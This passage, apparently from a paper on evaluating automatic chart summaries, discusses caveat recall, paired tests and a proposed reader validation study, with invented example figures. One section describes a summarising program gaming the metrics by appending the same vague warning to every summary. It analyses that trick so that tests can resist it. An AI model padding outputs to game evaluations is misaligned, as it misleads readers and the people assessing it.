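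This test doesn't require a complete list of caveats, because the researchers know what they changed. They still need a person or model to judge whether a summary states the caveat. If that judge wrongly finds the caveat in one summary in twenty, for both altered and unaltered charts, most of the error cancels in the subtraction.

But the test covers only the alterations that researchers think of. A program could do well on truncated axes and new definitions and still miss a change in which stations the railway counts. Doing well on the test also doesn't show that readers understand the warning. "Series break, 2022" would count as a mention of the new definition, though many passengers wouldn't know what it means.

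### How a stock warning scores

A program can try to satisfy all these measures by ending every summary with the same sentence: "Axes may be truncated, data may be missing and definitions may have changed." Factual-consistency checks do little to prevent this, because "may" makes the sentence hard to refute.

The caveat recall score depends on the matching rule. A lenient judge would count this warning as a mention of all three caveats and give Summary A with the warning 3/3, the same as Summary B. A strict judge would require details specific to the chart, such as 88%, 2019 to 2021 and the change from 5 to 10 minutes, and would give it 0/3. Weighted recall has the same weakness, with a score of 1 under lenient matching and 0 under strict matching. Strict matching is therefore essential, even though it will sometimes reject a reasonable paraphrase.

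The reader test is easier to fool if it uses only misleading charts, because a vague warning may make some people cautious, and caution is correct on the train chart. Including sound charts fixes this. Suppose a second railway has the same figures, but with one definition, no missing years and bars that start at zero. The table gives invented shares of readers who say the trains became more punctual. The last row is for a program that adds B's caveats for the first railway and none for the second.

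| Program's output | Train chart (10% of informed readers say yes) | Sound chart (95% of informed readers say yes) | Average distance from informed readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A for both charts | 70% | 85% | 35 points |
| Summary A and the stock warning for both | 50% | 65% | 35 points |
| Caveats only where the chart requires them | 30% | 85% | 15 points |

The stock warning moves readers 20 points closer to the truth about the first railway but 20 points further from it about the second. With nine sound charts for every misleading one, the warning would roughly double readers' average distance from the truth, from 15 points to 31.

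A stock warning scores zero on the paired test, because the difference between the two versions is zero whether a lenient judge finds the caveat in every summary or a strict judge finds it in none. Always writing Summary A also scores zero. The test therefore can't distinguish a program that never warns from one that always does, but neither scores higher than a program that warns when it should.

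### Proposed: a validation study

None of these designs can be trusted until someone has compared its scores with what people believe after reading the summaries. The most direct study would use pairs of summaries that are identical except for one caveat.

A study could reasonably start with forty charts: ten with truncated axes, ten with missing periods, ten with changed definitions and ten sound ones. Each chart has three summaries: a basic one without errors, the same one with a specific caveat added, and the same one with a stock warning of about equal length added instead. Comparing the last two shows whether readers respond to the content of a caveat or only to an added warning. For the sound charts, the specific caveat is true but harmless, such as "Figures are rounded to whole percentages."

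Each reader sees only one version of any chart. A fourth group gets the data table and all the notes instead of a summary. No one should see more than about ten charts, because people who meet many caveats will start to look for them. Each version of a chart needs 93 answers, the number worked out earlier for Summaries A and B, so 40 charts in four versions need 14,880 answers, or 1,488 readers with ten charts each. Repeating the three summary versions with the charts visible would take another 1,116 readers, but without this part the study would provide little evidence about truncated axes.

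**Outcome.** Readers answer a question about what happened, with "can't tell" among the options, and say how confident they are. Someone who hasn't seen the summaries writes the questions in advance. For each pair, the effect of the caveat is the weight *w* defined above, except that negative values are kept because a badly worded caveat could make readers more confused.

Researchers then score both summaries in every pair with BLEU, ChartVE, ChaTS-Critic, VCS, ChartFI-Bench's metrics and caveat recall. A useful metric gives the higher score to the summary that left readers closer to the informed answers, and its score rises most for the caveats that helped most. For the sound charts, the two scores should be nearly the same. Adding a sentence can't raise a summary's ChartVE score, so ChartVE will never give the summary with the caveat a higher score.

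The estimates would still be imprecise. With 93 readers per version, a measured effect of 20 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points. With 40 charts, a correlation of 0.5 between a metric and readers' beliefs would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7. Adding charts would help more than adding readers per chart in choosing between metrics.

The same materials can test whether a model can substitute for human readers. Researchers would give the model the same summaries and questions and, for each kind of caveat, compare how its answers shift with how people's answers shift. A model that reacts to a changed definition as people do could replace them for charts with that caveat, even if its answers about truncated axes are useless.
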